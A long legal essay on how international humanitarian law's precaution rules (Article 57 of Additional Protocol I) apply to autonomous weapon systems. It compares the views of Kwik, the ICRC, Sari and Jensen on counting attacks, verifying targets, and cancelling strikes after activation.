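Kwik's method is easy to apply to a ship's gun that destroys eight missiles in two minutes. The interceptions happen close to the ship and within seconds of each other, so they count as one attack. The precautions also apply to defensive fire, but a single assessment of the surrounding sea and sky is enough.

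If missiles keep coming at short intervals for an hour, they raise the same problem as the forty vehicles, but over time instead of space. Each interception closely follows the last, but the situation may change during the hour, for example if a civilian aircraft enters the area. It would be odd to demand a formal new assessment in the middle of a salvo, but also odd if a commander never had to look again because the enemy never paused. A lull between salvos is a natural point to end one attack and begin another. If there is no lull, the commander can still reconsider when the radar picture changes, and the duty to cancel covers a civilian aircraft that she becomes aware of during the attack.

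Interceptions should be grouped by whether they put the same civilians at risk, and the distance between them is only a rough measure of that. When a ship's gun destroys two missiles arriving from opposite directions over empty water, the interceptions may be kilometres apart, but treating them as two attacks would achieve nothing. But if the same gun protects a base in a town, debris may fall on different neighbourhoods depending on where each missile breaks up.

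### The missing numbers

Kwik's method sets no fixed distance or period, so two careful commanders could look at the same map and one could see a single attack where the other saw three. This is a serious weakness in a test that is supposed to settle when legal duties begin.

The law of armed conflict has never put a number on "excessive" harm or "feasible" precautions, and one can reasonably argue that it shouldn't put one on how close engagements must be to count as a single attack. A limit of, say, 500 metres and ten minutes would be too strict in a desert and too loose in a crowded market. But commanders already have to apply vague standards to each attack, and if what counts as an attack is also vague, the uncertainties add up. Two lawyers might then disagree about whether the harm was excessive without noticing that they were talking about different sets of strikes.

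Armed forces could reduce the uncertainty by writing default distances and periods into their orders for particular weapons and types of terrain. An expert manual could also help by working through typical cases. Völkerrechtsblog's author profile, *Jonathan Kwik*, lists him on the drafting team for a manual on the international law of artificial intelligence in warfare, a project that runs from 2025 to 2027. Such manuals do not bind states, but military lawyers use them, and agreed examples would help more here than another general formula.

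### Choosing the convenient grouping afterwards

Vague limits also let commanders group strikes after the results are known. Suppose a system destroys a rocket launcher in a field, and twenty minutes later and two kilometres away it hits an old supply truck, killing six civilians. If the strikes are separate attacks, the deaths must be weighed against the value of the truck alone. If they are one attack, the commander can count the launcher's value as well. The strikes are close enough for either view to be arguable, and a commander under investigation would have good reason to argue for one attack.

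Proportionality depends on what the commander expected, and this is the best protection against her regrouping engagements afterwards to make the result look better. A court should accept only a grouping that she could reasonably have adopted before the weapon fired, on the information she had then. If her orders stated in advance which engagements she was assessing together, an investigator could hold her to that grouping. For a weapon that searches for its own targets, she could specify only an area and a period, but even that would stop her from changing the grouping later.

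Kwik's method sets only a maximum, so it does not prevent a commander from splitting a series of strikes so finely that no single assessment covers their combined risk. The duty of constant care in Article 57(1) might cover the worst cases, but a rule against artificial splitting would do so more reliably. The simplest fix would be to treat engagements that are plainly close together as one attack, even if the commander would prefer to separate them.

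### A common plan instead of distance

Engagements could also be grouped by the commander's objective or plan instead of by proximity. Commanders tend to think in these terms, and when Judge Bossa described the assault and sweep at Mongbwalu as "one planned violent attack", the plan was a large part of what made them one attack. Under this approach, the two strikes on the convoy would be one attack if the commander's aim throughout was to destroy the convoy. The engagements in the five villages might also be one attack if the swarm's task was to disable a single armoured brigade.

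A plan is sometimes a better guide to military advantage than distance. If a force attacks two bridges twenty kilometres apart to trap an enemy column between them, destroying only one achieves little, because the column can leave by the other. A test based on distance seems to require assessing each bridge separately, which would miss most of the reason for attacking either.

Plans are hard to use for grouping engagements because they can be defined at any scale. Destroying a convoy is part of cutting a supply line, which is part of winning a campaign, so a commander could describe almost any week of fighting as carrying out one plan. Because she writes the plan, she could adjust this measure even more easily than a vague distance. A plan also does not help an autonomous system recognise where one attack ends, whereas the system can at least measure how far it has flown and how long ago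 it fired.

Most importantly, civilians near the second bridge face the same danger regardless of the plan. An operation's purpose can stay the same all day while a street fills with people and empties again. Proximity is therefore a more useful measure than purpose for verifying targets and for noticing that an attack has become unlawful.

The two criteria could be combined, so that engagements far apart in time or space would always be separate attacks, and a commander could use her plan to divide closer ones further. Strikes on two tanks in the same field would be one attack if she wanted to stop the same advance, and might be two if they belonged to unrelated missions. This would prevent a broad plan from turning a whole campaign into one attack, but it would still separate the bridges. A lawyer could instead use the plan to assess military advantage and proximity for everything else.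 That fits awkwardly with the Protocol, because Article 57(2) sets out the duty to verify and the duty to weigh civilian harm a few lines apart and uses the word "attack" in both for what the commander is planning.

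## Whether every legal check can be made at activation

If a weapon finds its own targets, activation is the obvious time for the commander to make all the required legal assessments, however many there are, because a person is still in charge then and may not be later. The ICRC holds that the commander must have judged every possible strike by that point. Aurel Sari, who teaches international law at the University of Exeter, argues that the commander cannot complete the assessments that early.

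### Many attacks that start together

In its position paper, reissued in March 2026 with editorial changes, the ICRC counts each instance of an autonomous weapon system selecting and engaging a specific person or object as an attack, whether the system fires once or several times. The ICRC also holds that every such attack begins at activation.

The theory therefore counts attacks by target but treats each one as beginning with the human act. In the valley, the strikes that destroyed the three vehicles were three attacks, all of which began when the commander switched the system on. Oddly, this means that an attack may have been under way for hours against a vehicle that had not yet entered the valley, and that the commander cannot know at activation how many attacks she is starting. But the theory avoids the worst fault of counting by activation, which is that leaving the system on merges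 its strikes into one attack.

The ICRC gives two reasons for requiring legal judgements before activation. The first is that only people can make them. Machines may carry out technical tasks, but in the ICRC's view a human has to judge whether an object is a military objective and whether the machine's processes are good enough for the attack to be lawful. Since nobody intervenes in target selection after activation, people must make these judgements beforehand. The second reason is an analogy with the law on mines.

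The ICRC's argument from human judgement does not show that the attack must start early. If only humans can make the legal assessments, they must make them early, but they can do so before the attack begins. Article 57 places many of its duties on people who plan an attack, and staff planning an air raid may assess its targets days before the raid starts. The main practical effect of an early start is that the whole search falls within the attack, so the duty to cancel or suspend applies throughout.

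Under the theory, commanders must assess in advance all the strikes the system could make, "whoever or whatever may trigger such strikes", over the entire area and period in which it is active. They must also allow for every relevant and reasonably foreseeable change between activation and strike. The commander in the valley, for example, must consider what besides enemy armour could look like enemy armour to this particular sensor before nightfall, and who might be standing next to it. A longer period or a larger area gives her more possibilities to assess. The ICRC accepts that such an assessment is possible only under strict constraints, and bases its treaty proposals on those constraints.

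The type of target also matters, because its legal status must be unlikely to change before the strike. Tanks, warships and military radars are military objectives by nature, so their status is fairly stable. A hotel where troops are staying for a few nights, or a bridge that enemy forces are about to cross, may be a military objective in the morning but not in the evening. People are the hardest case because, to a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look much like one about to raise it and fire.

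### The comparison with mines

The ICRC's analogy rests on Amended Protocol II, a 1996 set of rules on mines and booby traps under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Additional Protocol I prohibits "indiscriminate attacks". The mine protocol repeats part of that wording but prohibits "indiscriminate use", which it defines by where and how someone places the weapon. A soldier can therefore break the rule when he buries a mine, even if nobody comes near it for months. The ICRC treats activating an autonomous weapon as equivalent to placing a mine.

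Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac had explored the same analogy more tentatively in their 2021 SIPRI study. They wrote that if an attack begins with the act that triggers it, activation is "probably most similar" to placing a mine. They noted a possible exception for systems activated outside the area of operations that start searching only on arrival. They also considered dating the attack from the moment a person or object is directly endangered, which could be when the system starts comparing sensor data with its profiles, first identifies a possible target, or selects one. The attack would then begin at activation only if everything in the search area counts as endangered from that point. The United States suggested in a 2019 working paper that merely activating a weapon system might not be an attack.

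Mine law is a sensible source of guidance because governments have written detailed rules to deal with the time between placing a mine and its explosion. But the change in wording from "attacks" to "use" can support either side. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac suggest that the drafters may have regarded the two as equivalent. The drafters may equally have doubted that burying a mine was an attack and chosen "use" so that the rule would cover it. In that case, the duties at placement come from a special agreement about mines, and no such agreement exists for a drone that finds and attacks tanks.

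Sari objects that mines work differently. A mine reacts to whatever presses on it or comes close, whereas a Harpy searches for and selects targets. A mine cannot examine its victim, so any examination has to happen before someone lays it. The comparison with mines therefore doesn't account for the possibility that a system able to examine a target might be able to carry out a further check on the spot.

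Even mine law regulates what happens after a mine is laid. Amended Protocol II requires measures such as fencing and monitoring, and limits how long some mines stay active. If activating an autonomous weapon resembles laying a mine, the commander still has duties afterwards.

### What target verification consists of

Article 57(2)(a)(i) describes target verification as though it were one task. Sari divides it into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, legal characterization, and identifying the individual target, which he calls individuation.

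The attacker gathers information about the possible target and the situation around it. In a 1973 commentary on the draft Protocol, the ICRC mentioned land and air reconnaissance, and treated a complete lack of information about a military objective as a bar to attack. Reliability is a separate matter, since a photograph may be a week old or the enemy may have planted a false report. Legal characterization, the only element the treaty spells out, means deciding whether, on these facts, the object is a military objective that no special rule protects. Individuation means confirming that the object about to be hit is the one that was assessed. In NATO procedure this happens at "positive identification", shortly before firing.

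Sari's case against the ICRC depends mostly on the need to identify each particular object. Deciding that mobile rocket launchers are military objectives does not establish whether the object in front of the sensor is a rocket launcher or a lorry. Sari traces the treaty's focus on particular objects to the ICRC's own draft rules of the 1950s, which called for attackers to make sure that objectives were "duly identified".

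He finds the same approach in the courts. When the Yugoslavia tribunal tried Pavle Strugar over the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges looked for credible intelligence about the specific target and found none. They did not accept a bare claim that enemy forces might have been inside the walls. In its 2006 ruling on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required thoroughly verified information about the identity and activities of the particular civilian. Under both rulings, a general belief about a place or a group is not enough. But a person had chosen the target in each case, so the judges did not have to decide what a commander must do when her last decision comes before anyone knows what the target will be.

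Verification also has to stay current until the engagement. Britain's military manual gives the example of an enemy headquarters that stops being a military objective once the formation has moved elsewhere. Under the Danish and Norwegian manuals, putting a target on an approved list does not discharge the duty to verify it. Headquarters staff may validate the description in a target's folder weeks before the strike. When a commander activates a system that will choose its own target, nobody can yet match a particular object to that description. Sari concludes that the commander cannot fully discharge the duty at that point, and calls activation "the wrong legal moment" for most of the precautions.

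None of these checks requires certainty. Attackers must do what is feasible, and governments differ on how sure they must be. Norway asks whether the target is more likely than not to be lawful, while France and Spain ask for "reasonable certainty". Sari thinks no fixed threshold is right, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the danger of misidentifying the target.

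The ICRC has a possible answer to Sari's point that no individual target exists at activation. A commander can verify an unknown target by verifying everything it could turn out to be. If a warship's crew know that nothing civilian could approach them at three times the speed of sound, they know before activation that anything the gun selects on that basis will be a missile, whether it is the first or the eighth. Sari is right, but the point hardly matters in such surroundings. It matters in the valley if tractors or buses could match the target profile, because an advance assessment comes closer to a guess as the number of civilian objects that could match increases.

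### Who does what after launch

Sari examines two configurations based on real weapons. One follows the Harpy, which its users can launch without knowing where the enemy's radars are. The other extends the SPICE-250, a bomb that can recognise targets from images. According to its manufacturer, Rafael, a pilot normally selects a target type and allocates a target to each weapon. In Sari's version, the system looks for both mobile air-defence systems and self-propelled guns and chooses among them itself.

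| Element | Harpy configuration | SPICE-250 configuration |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | People assemble a library of hostile radar signals; the system detects signals in its area | People prepare target profiles; the system searches the area and detects candidates |
| Assessing reliability | People set the required certainty; the system compares each signal with the library | People set the required certainty; the system compares what it sees with learned features |
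| Legal characterization | People, before launch | People, before launch, unless the system later alters the profiles or thresholds |
| Identifying the individual target | The system confirms the radar and attacks it | The system ranks the candidates, chooses one, tracks it and confirms the match |

In the Harpy configuration, the system has fairly little to do. The same radar emission places an object in the target category and confirms it as an individual target, so little is left to interpret. The system attacks as soon as it has a match, so it does not have to keep track of the same target over time. If the radar stops emitting before impact, the Harpy breaks off the attack.

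The second system has to do more. It recognises a gun by visual features that stand in for the legally relevant facts, so its reliability depends on how well the features match those facts. It also has to track the chosen gun from detection to impact so that it hits the same one. Sari adds that a system which adjusted its own profiles or thresholds might be redefining the legal category as well as applying it. That concern is more speculative, since Rafael describes the weapon as learning a target's characteristics before the strike.

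In both configurations, Sari treats the legal characterization as complete before launch. This is hard to reconcile with his argument that verification is about particular objects. A system could correctly identify a self-propelled gun in the yard of a military museum and still be attacking a civilian object. At least part of the legal characterization must therefore wait until someone or something has found the individual gun. This strengthens Sari's conclusion about timing, but it also gives the machine, or a person in contact with it, a harder task than his division of labour suggests.

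### Why verification comes before proportionality

If the target turns out to be a farmer's truck, there is no military advantage to weigh against the civilian harm. The attack is unlawful even if the truck is empty and the road deserted. A commander who weighed advantage against harm before verifying the target might also count the advantage of destroying an army truck when the truck was never the army's.

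Sari also argues on practical grounds that the proportionality rule cannot be applied until a target is chosen, because nobody can estimate the civilian harm or military advantage without knowing the actual target's nature, function, location and surroundings. He says the same of the duty to select means that minimise civilian harm and, if the system ranks several possible targets, of the duty to prefer the one whose destruction would endanger civilians least.

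The ICRC agrees that the user of an autonomous weapon cannot assess a future strike in specific terms, but it concludes that she must make sure no possible strike would be disproportionate. In practice this looks like a worst-case test. She might confine the system to a stretch of desert where destroying even the least valuable target would justify the greatest harm she could reasonably expect. Sari could welcome this as careful planning and still deny that it fulfils the proportionality rule. If the worst possible strike would be disproportionate, the ICRC's view does not allow her to launch, while Sari's does if there is a reliable way to weigh harm against military advantage later.

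Sari describes three options. The system can send its sensor data to a person who makes the decision, but this takes time and needs a working data link. The system can do the weighing itself, although Sari reports near-universal agreement that current AI systems lack the sophistication for it. Or the designers can program the system to break off whenever it detects a risk to civilians. This requires less advanced technology, but it would rule out many missions. It would also be hard to apply to property, because a weapon that can avoid people may still have trouble finding a target with no civilian building, vehicle or crop nearby.

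### SIPRI's three questions

In 2021, Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac left open how far in advance a user may assess an attack, when she may assume that the assessment is still valid after activation, and whether she then has to continue it or make a new one. The dominant view among governments seemed to be that the answers depend on the surroundings, and that a busy, changing environment requires an assessment closer to the use of force. Some states and experts went further and argued that the duty of constant care requires continued supervision. Others replied that only feasible precautions are required.

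The ICRC doesn't set a number of hours for how far ahead a commander may assess a strike. She may do so as far ahead as she can foresee the relevant changes, using information she keeps collecting up to the launch. Sari's answer would vary by element of the legal assessment. Staff could decide months ahead that a type of rocket launcher is a military objective, but nobody can identify the individual launcher until it has been found.

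The ICRC's reasoning implies that an assessment stays valid while events remain within what the commander foresaw, which is why the ICRC wants targets whose status is unlikely to change. For Sari, an earlier determination holds only as long as sufficiently current intelligence supports it. If something improbable happens and nobody notices, the commander may still have made an adequate assessment by the ICRC's reasoning. On Sari's account, the verification was out of date, but the commander has broken the law only if a better check was feasible.

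Sari's answer to the last question is plainly yes. Verification continues until the engagement, and a machine may carry out some of it. The ICRC's answer is more complicated because it places the human assessments before activation, yet also says that attackers must, where feasible, keep collecting and analysing information during the attack. It adds that instructions given in advance are not sufficient precautions alone. Since the attack lasts from activation to strike, the commander must make a complete assessment at the start and then update it as far as she can. If the weapon is out of contact, updating may not be feasible, and civilians' safety then depends almost entirely on the quality of her forecast.

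### Whether a machine may apply the law

Eric Talbot Jensen, a law professor at Brigham Young University, argues in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020) that Article 57 does not demand human judgement. He thus rejects the premise that would require every assessment to be made at activation. In his reading, the rules "prescribe a particular analysis that must be completed", and machines may one day complete it as well as people, or better. He accepts that machines cannot yet exercise human-like judgement, but regards this as a technical limit. He also holds that the duties continue until the attack is actually launched, so a sufficiently capable system could carry out the analysis when it reached the target.

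Jensen quotes Paul Ney, then general counsel of the US Department of Defense, who said in 2019 that the existing treaties do not seek to enhance "human control" as such. Jensen also relies on the fact that governments have not agreed that the law requires human involvement. This is good evidence that they have not accepted a new rule, but it does not settle what the words they adopted in 1977 mean. He acknowledges that Greece and Germany think the law already requires a degree of human control over selecting and engaging targets.

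Sari makes a stronger case from the text of Article 57, which identifies who owes the duties but not which tools they may use to fulfil them. He also points out that the French version, *ceux qui préparent ou décident une attaque*, is not confined to natural persons. This matters little, since even a duty that falls only on people leaves open whether they may use a machine to carry it out.

Combatants already rely on checks they have not made themselves. Jensen cites the legal scholar Merel Ekelhof's example of an F-16 pilot who bombs a target he cannot see in bad weather. The pilot trusts the staff who validated the target, the aircraft's computer and the weapon's guidance system. But people at headquarters had examined that particular target, whereas no one has examined the fourth vehicle in the valley. The example therefore supports dividing the work among people and machines more clearly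 than it supports leaving the last legal judgement to a machine.

The practical reply to Jensen is that terms such as "excessive" call for judgements about values and context. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist whom Jensen quotes, observes that the law is vague by design, whereas a system that learns from examples needs precise labels. A better system might overcome this difficulty. The other reply, one of principle, is that the law requires people to make these judgements, even if a machine would never make a mistake. Richard Moyes of Article 36, whom Sari cites, said that programming a machine to identify and attack military objectives without human legal judgement about the specific target was "an abrogation of human agency with respect to the law".

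Sari thinks this principle leaves its supporters with a dilemma. If a human must legally assess each target, and only the machine finds that target, no autonomous weapon can be lawful. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti accept that conclusion. The ICRC does not, so Sari argues it must give up the claim that nobody may delegate legal assessments to a machine.

The ICRC can avoid the dilemma when a person can judge in advance everything that the system might strike, because the machine then only has to find one of the things already judged. This condition can be met for missiles approaching a ship and perhaps for radars in an empty desert. It would exclude many of the newer uses that militaries are interested in, though the ICRC would probably not regard that as a defect.

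Sari's alternative also has limits. He says the law requires human involvement, other things being equal, when people can feasibly verify a target and would do so more reliably than the machine. He would allow a machine to perform all four elements only if it could verify targets to the required standard and the military benefit of relying on it outweighed the likely humanitarian harm. He also argues that a system can apply the legal presumption of civilian status in cases of doubt by holding fire whenever its confidence in a match falls below a set level.

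Damian Copeland, another scholar of weapons law, reads "doubt" in the treaty as something that humans experience. A more practical problem is that a system could identify a particular model of truck with 99 per cent confidence but have no information about who was using it.

Governments in the UN talks agreed in 2019 that humans must retain responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac note that this does not settle how far people may rely on machines to comply with the law. Sari finds a similar ambiguity in the June 2026 draft from the talks, which called for "assessment of legal obligations by a human". The phrase could mean that a person must carry out every assessment, or only that a person must answer for it.

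### An ambulance at the third engagement

Suppose the commander activates a system at 08.00 against one model of armoured personnel carrier. It destroys a carrier at 09.00 and another at 10.00. At 10.30 the crew of a third carrier remove its machine gun, paint red crosses on its sides and begin using the carrier only to move the wounded. The law now protects it from attack as a medical vehicle. The system finds it at 11.00. The carrier's shape and heat still match the profile, and the sensors cannot detect the crosses.

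On the ICRC's theory, the attack on this carrier began at 08.00, when the carrier was a lawful target. But the ICRC also requires the target to be a military objective when the weapon hits it, so the lawful start does not excuse the strike. The commander's compliance depends on whether she should have foreseen the change, and she probably should have. Armies move their wounded in armoured vehicles, and two successful strikes made it more likely that there would be wounded to move. She could have set a shorter mission, kept a person watching, or chosen a system able to recognise the emblem. The case shows that limiting targets to objects that are military by nature reduces but does not eliminate the risk that their status will change.

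For Sari, nobody had verified the third carrier before 11.00, and the first two engagements provided no evidence about it. The system then correctly identified the vehicle as the model it was searching for, but the legal characterization, which the operator had settled for the whole category at 08.00, was wrong for this carrier. Either a system that could detect the crosses or a person who received images of the carrier had to check it again. Jensen would require the same analysis at 11.00, whether a person or a system performed it.

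If each activation counts as one attack, the commander must make a single assessment in advance, at 08.00, and stop the attack if a problem becomes apparent. Under Kwik's test, the third strike would probably be a separate attack requiring a fresh assessment, because it comes an hour after the second. A fresh assessment at 10.55 would protect the ambulance only if it drew on new information, since relying on the 08.00 intelligence would lead to the same mistake.

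A change in the other direction causes less trouble. If the enemy requisitions a civilian truck at 10.30 and loads it with ammunition, the truck may be a lawful target at 11.00. On the ICRC's dating, the attack on it began while it was still a civilian object. The ICRC would not condemn the strike for that reason, because it too looks at the truck's status when the weapon hits. It would object to including ordinary trucks in the target profile at all.

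The theories differ mainly when nobody is watching. If an observer reports the red crosses at 10.45, everyone accepts that the commander must stop the strike if she can. Without such a report, an investigator who followed the ICRC would concentrate on 08.00, asking what the commander knew about the enemy's medical evacuation and why she allowed the mission to last three hours. One who followed Sari would also ask what the system could detect at 11.00 and whether it could have shown the carrier to a person before firing.

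## When the commander must stop the next engagement

Under Article 57(2)(b) of Additional Protocol I, an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" if it "becomes apparent" that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected civilian harm would be excessive. This rule requires a commander to call off a strike on a vehicle newly marked with red crosses.

If a system strikes at 09.00, 10.00 and 11.00, the commander has two hours between the first and last strikes in which she might learn of a reason to stop the next one, but the rule does not specify how hard she must try to find out.

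### Who has to stop the attack

The neighbouring duties fall on people who plan or decide upon an attack, but Article 57(2)(b) does not specify who must comply. Jean-François Quéguiner, then a legal adviser at the ICRC, argues in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (2006) that it binds every level of the armed forces, above all the people carrying out the attack, who may see things the planners could not. In his example, a tank driver ordered to fire at a bridge notices fleeing civilians sheltering under it and must at least suspend the attack, to let them leave or to ask for confirmation of the order.

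Some governments have tried to narrow the group of people bound by the duty to stop an attack. Switzerland once declared that this part of Article 57 bound only commanders at battalion or group level and above, but it later withdrew the reservation. The United Kingdom limits the duty to people who have both the authority and the "practical possibility" to stop the attack. *Active and Passive Precautions in Air and Missile Warfare* (Sassòli and Quintin, 2014) treats the practical limit as obvious, but holds that anyone who knows an attack is unlawful and is able to stop it must do so, whatever their rank. On that view, an operator who sees the red crosses and can abort the attack must do so without waiting for the commander to return.

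Critics of the rule reply that individual soldiers cannot judge proportionality in a coordinated operation. If a force is destroying every bridge over a river to halt an army, each pilot may think that destroying his bridge is not worth the civilian harm, even though the operation as a whole is lawful. Quéguiner accepts this difficulty but denies that soldiers may therefore simply follow orders. The operator of an autonomous system is often in the pilot's position, since she may see one strike without knowing what the series is meant to achieve. She can suspend the strike and ask, but only if the system can pause. If its only safeguard is self-destruction, she has to choose between losing the weapon and letting the strike go ahead, and she may hesitate too long.

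### What "becomes apparent" means

Sassòli and Quintin read "if it becomes apparent" narrowly. In their view, the duty to stop an attack arises only when the attacker becomes fully aware that it is unlawful, and negligence falls under the separate duty to verify targets. They rely partly on the negotiations of the 1970s, when Brazil wanted to replace the phrase with "if they perceive". After being told that "apparent" was equivalent to "evident", Brazil said it understood the word to mean "becoming aware".

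Quéguiner seems to set the threshold lower. On 14 April 1999, NATO aircraft had already attacked a convoy in Yugoslavia several times when planners began to doubt that it was military, because Yugoslav forces did not usually travel in such large convoys. They suspended the operation for more than twenty minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. When they learned that the convoy included civilian vehicles as well as military ones, they cancelled all further attacks. Quéguiner treats this as an application of Article 57(2)(b), even though the planners had only doubts when they paused.

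The treaty sets the same condition for suspending an attack as for cancelling it, which supports Sassòli and Quintin's view. But it would be strange to require certainty before a pause that is meant to resolve doubt. Reasonable doubt seems a better threshold for suspension, at least when waiting would do little harm.

Whether the commander must stop also depends on who the problem has to be apparent to. A system's camera may record a crowd around the next truck while its software ignores the crowd, because the target profile covers only trucks. If nobody receives the picture, nothing has become apparent on the narrow reading. The objection to the commander's conduct would have to be that she chose a system that does not transmit such pictures, which falls under a different rule.

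### Whether the commander has to keep watching

Article 57(2)(b) is worded as a duty to react, but other parts of Article 57 give more support to a duty to monitor. Quéguiner notes that an attacker must update the information about the target if time passes between planning and attack. He also argues that the duty of constant care in Article 57(1) has independent legal force. A commander who switches off her screen after the first strike may therefore comply with a narrow reading of the duty to cancel and still breach one of these other duties.

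*Humanizing siege warfare* (2021), an article on the law of sieges, goes further and finds a duty of continuous monitoring in Article 57(2)(b) itself. It considers whether encircling and isolating a town can count as an attack under Article 49(1), and argues that the besieging force must keep checking whether the siege is still proportionate. A siege that seemed proportionate in its first week, when the shops still had food, may no longer be proportionate by its tenth.

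If all the engagements in a long activation count as one attack, the activation resembles a siege, because the commander's original estimate can go out of date in both. A commander might call a week of autonomous strikes a single attack so that she has to assess it only once. If the comparison to a siege is right, she would still have to monitor the strikes all week, which removes much of the benefit of counting them as one attack.

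Harm builds up differently in a siege than in successive engagements by an autonomous weapon system. Hunger in a besieged town gets worse every day even if nobody fires, whereas a system searching an empty valley harms nobody until it strikes. A good check shortly before each engagement might therefore protect civilians nearly as well as watching the system all day. A besieging army is also present and can lift the siege, while a commander may have lost contact with her weapon.

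In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, weapons law scholar Tim McFarland argues that people need enough information about an attack, and enough ability to change what the weapon does, to carry out the duties they already have. He describes this as risk management, in which people look out for developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of a violation. He prescribes neither constant watching nor mere reaction. An hour over open sea might then require an occasional glance at the radar, while ten minutes over a market town might require someone's full attention.

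### The next shot, with and without a link

If an autonomous weapon system has destroyed one truck and found another, the commander's duties before the second shot depend on whether that shot is part of the same attack and whether she can still communicate with the system.

If both trucks are parked in the same yard and the link works, the commander can rely on her assessment of the yard for the second shot. She does not have to weigh civilian harm again from the beginning, but she has to stop if the video shows that the second truck is an ambulance. Sassòli and Quintin would require no more of her under Article 57(2)(b). The ICRC would also expect her to keep collecting information through the link where feasible. Sari would require a person or a machine to verify the second truck because it is a separate object.

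The second truck may instead be in a village eight kilometres away, an hour later. Under Kwik's test, engaging it would be a new attack, so the commander needs more than readiness to stop. She needs positive grounds for believing that this truck is a military objective and that the harm in this village would not be excessive, and a lack of bad news from the operator does not provide them. Unless she assessed the village in advance, the system has to hold fire until a person authorises it to engage. The ICRC would expect her to have made the main assessment before activation and to update it now. Someone who treats each activation as a single attack would require only that she respond to what she learns. Jensen would let a sufficiently capable machine carry out the new assessment.

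Without a link, the commander cannot stop the second shot in the yard and probably will not learn of any reason to. Her original assessment has to cover both shots, which seems acceptable if they are seconds apart and the system shuts down soon afterwards. McFarland observes that armed forces often tolerate some inability to intervene, as with missiles that nobody can guide in flight and mines left unsupervised for long periods. The ICRC wants systems that a user cannot monitor and deactivate to have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a backup that deactivates the weapon once it no longer serves its military purpose. If an observer tells the commander about the ambulance, she could still try to warn the people in the yard or ask another unit to bring the drone down.

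If the link is down and the second truck is in the distant village, a new assessment is due, but no one can make it. Kwik's approach implies that the commander should have set limits that ruled out a second attack. The ICRC would accept the strike only if her assessment before activation had properly covered it. Jensen would allow the system to make the assessment if it could do so well enough, and Sari would too, on stricter conditions. Someone who counts attacks by activation would see no new attack here, so the system could carry on within its original limits.

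If a cautious designer made the system stop searching whenever it lost contact, the enemy could disable it by jamming the link. Jamming is one of the main reasons armies want weapons that can work alone.

### Lost links and weapons that nobody can recall

Article 57(2)(b) does not use the word "feasible", although the ICRC's version of the customary rule requires attackers to do everything feasible to cancel or suspend an attack. The difference hardly matters when a link fails without warning, because commanders are not legally required to do the impossible. Sassòli and Quintin reason the same way about long-range missiles. Some Tomahawk cruise missiles take about 100 minutes to reach their targets, and how the duty applies during that time should depend on whether the design allows anyone to abort or divert them.

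If the attacker can redirect a weapon, the duty continues after launch. Quéguiner recounts a story from a NATO press briefing on 18 April 1999 about a pilot who had launched a weapon at an enemy radar and then noticed a church nearby. The pilot steered the weapon away, and it exploded harmlessly in the woods.

If commanders must stop an attack only when they can, an army could reduce its duties after launch by buying weapons that cannot be recalled. The duty to choose weapons that avoid or minimise civilian harm closes most of this loophole, because it applies before launch, when the commander can still choose one with a recall function. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot itself justify omitting precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. If a system fires too fast for anyone to intervene, and another weapon could do the job and leave time to intervene,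 the law may require the commander to use the other weapon. For the same reason, she may have to choose an autonomous system that she can quickly deactivate over one that she cannot.

Choosing a weapon without recall is still not always a failure of precaution. Over an empty desert, for example, recall might make no difference to any civilian. Quéguiner thinks states do not have to buy the most precise weapons on the market, but must use the precise weapons they have when this is practically possible. If the same reasoning applies to recall, a commander with a recallable drone available needs a good reason to send one without recall into a town. A commander who has no recallable drone does not break this rule just by lacking one, though she may have to give up the strike if she cannot otherwise keep it lawful.

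It also matters whether the commander could have expected to lose the link. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Michael Horowitz (2025), who worked in the Pentagon office that rewrote US policy on autonomous weapons, gives the military case for accepting that loss. He points out that electronic warfare in Ukraine can disrupt remotely piloted systems, and that the US military is preparing for possible combat in the Indo-Pacific without reliable communications. Military considerations count when deciding what is feasible, so this is a legitimate reason to use a weapon that works without a link. But a commander who expects jamming cannot later treat it as an accident, and has to plan the mission as though nobody will be able to stop it.

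Limits on when and where a weapon operates can partly replace a communications link. Charles Trumbull's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Lieber Institute, 2025) describes a hypothetical drone that recognises enemy armoured vehicles with 99 per cent accuracy but mistakes one school bus in ten for an armoured vehicle. If the commander sends it only at night and programs it to stay at least 500 feet from schools, she removes most of the danger to children without having to supervise it. These limits work because testing revealed the error and people know where school buses are at night. If testing misses an error, people may discover it only when the weapon makes it.

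### What one strike reveals about the next

Suppose a commander has several of these drones searching an area and the tests were more reassuring. She thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that the drones mistake only one school bus in a thousand, and a 5 per cent chance that a hidden fault makes them mistake one in ten. A drone then attacks the first bus that any of them meets. The probability of a fault rises from 5 per cent to about 84 per cent:

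(0.05 × 0.1) ÷ (0.05 × 0.1 + 0.95 × 0.001) ≈ 0.84

The figures are invented, but they show why a single misidentification can be enough reason to stop. A sound weapon would be so unlikely to attack a bus that such an attack is strong evidence of a fault. The fault probably affects every drone running the same software, including those in other units, so the commander should suspend all of her drones and warn the other units. If she had known about the one-in-ten error from the start, she would learn little about the drones from the strike, but she would learn that there were buses in the area.

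Read narrowly, Article 57(2)(b) might not require her to stop even at 84 per cent, because she knows that the drones are probably faulty but not that the next target is a bus. If the next engagement is a new attack, the duty to verify still requires her to stop, because she can no longer reasonably rely on the drones to identify targets. If it belongs to the same attack, a duty to stop is harder to establish, which is another reason to let serious doubt trigger a suspension. Stopping later does not excuse the first mistake. Quéguiner says that NATO's planners acted properly when they paused the attacks on the convoy, but could still be liable because their doubts should have arisen before the first wave.

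An unexpected crowd at the first target reflects local conditions. It may be market day, or people may have started to flee along that road. The commander should suspend strikes wherever the same cause is likely to have brought people out, but she may have no reason to stop a search in the next valley. The first strike can also draw a crowd, since neighbours and medics come to help, so a second strike close by soon afterwards needs particular care.

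If the front line has moved, vehicles in an area that the commander believed only the enemy was using may now belong to families returning home, or to her own side. She has to redraw the weapon system's search area. If she cannot send the new boundary to the system, she should recall the system, because every later engagement would depend on the old boundary.

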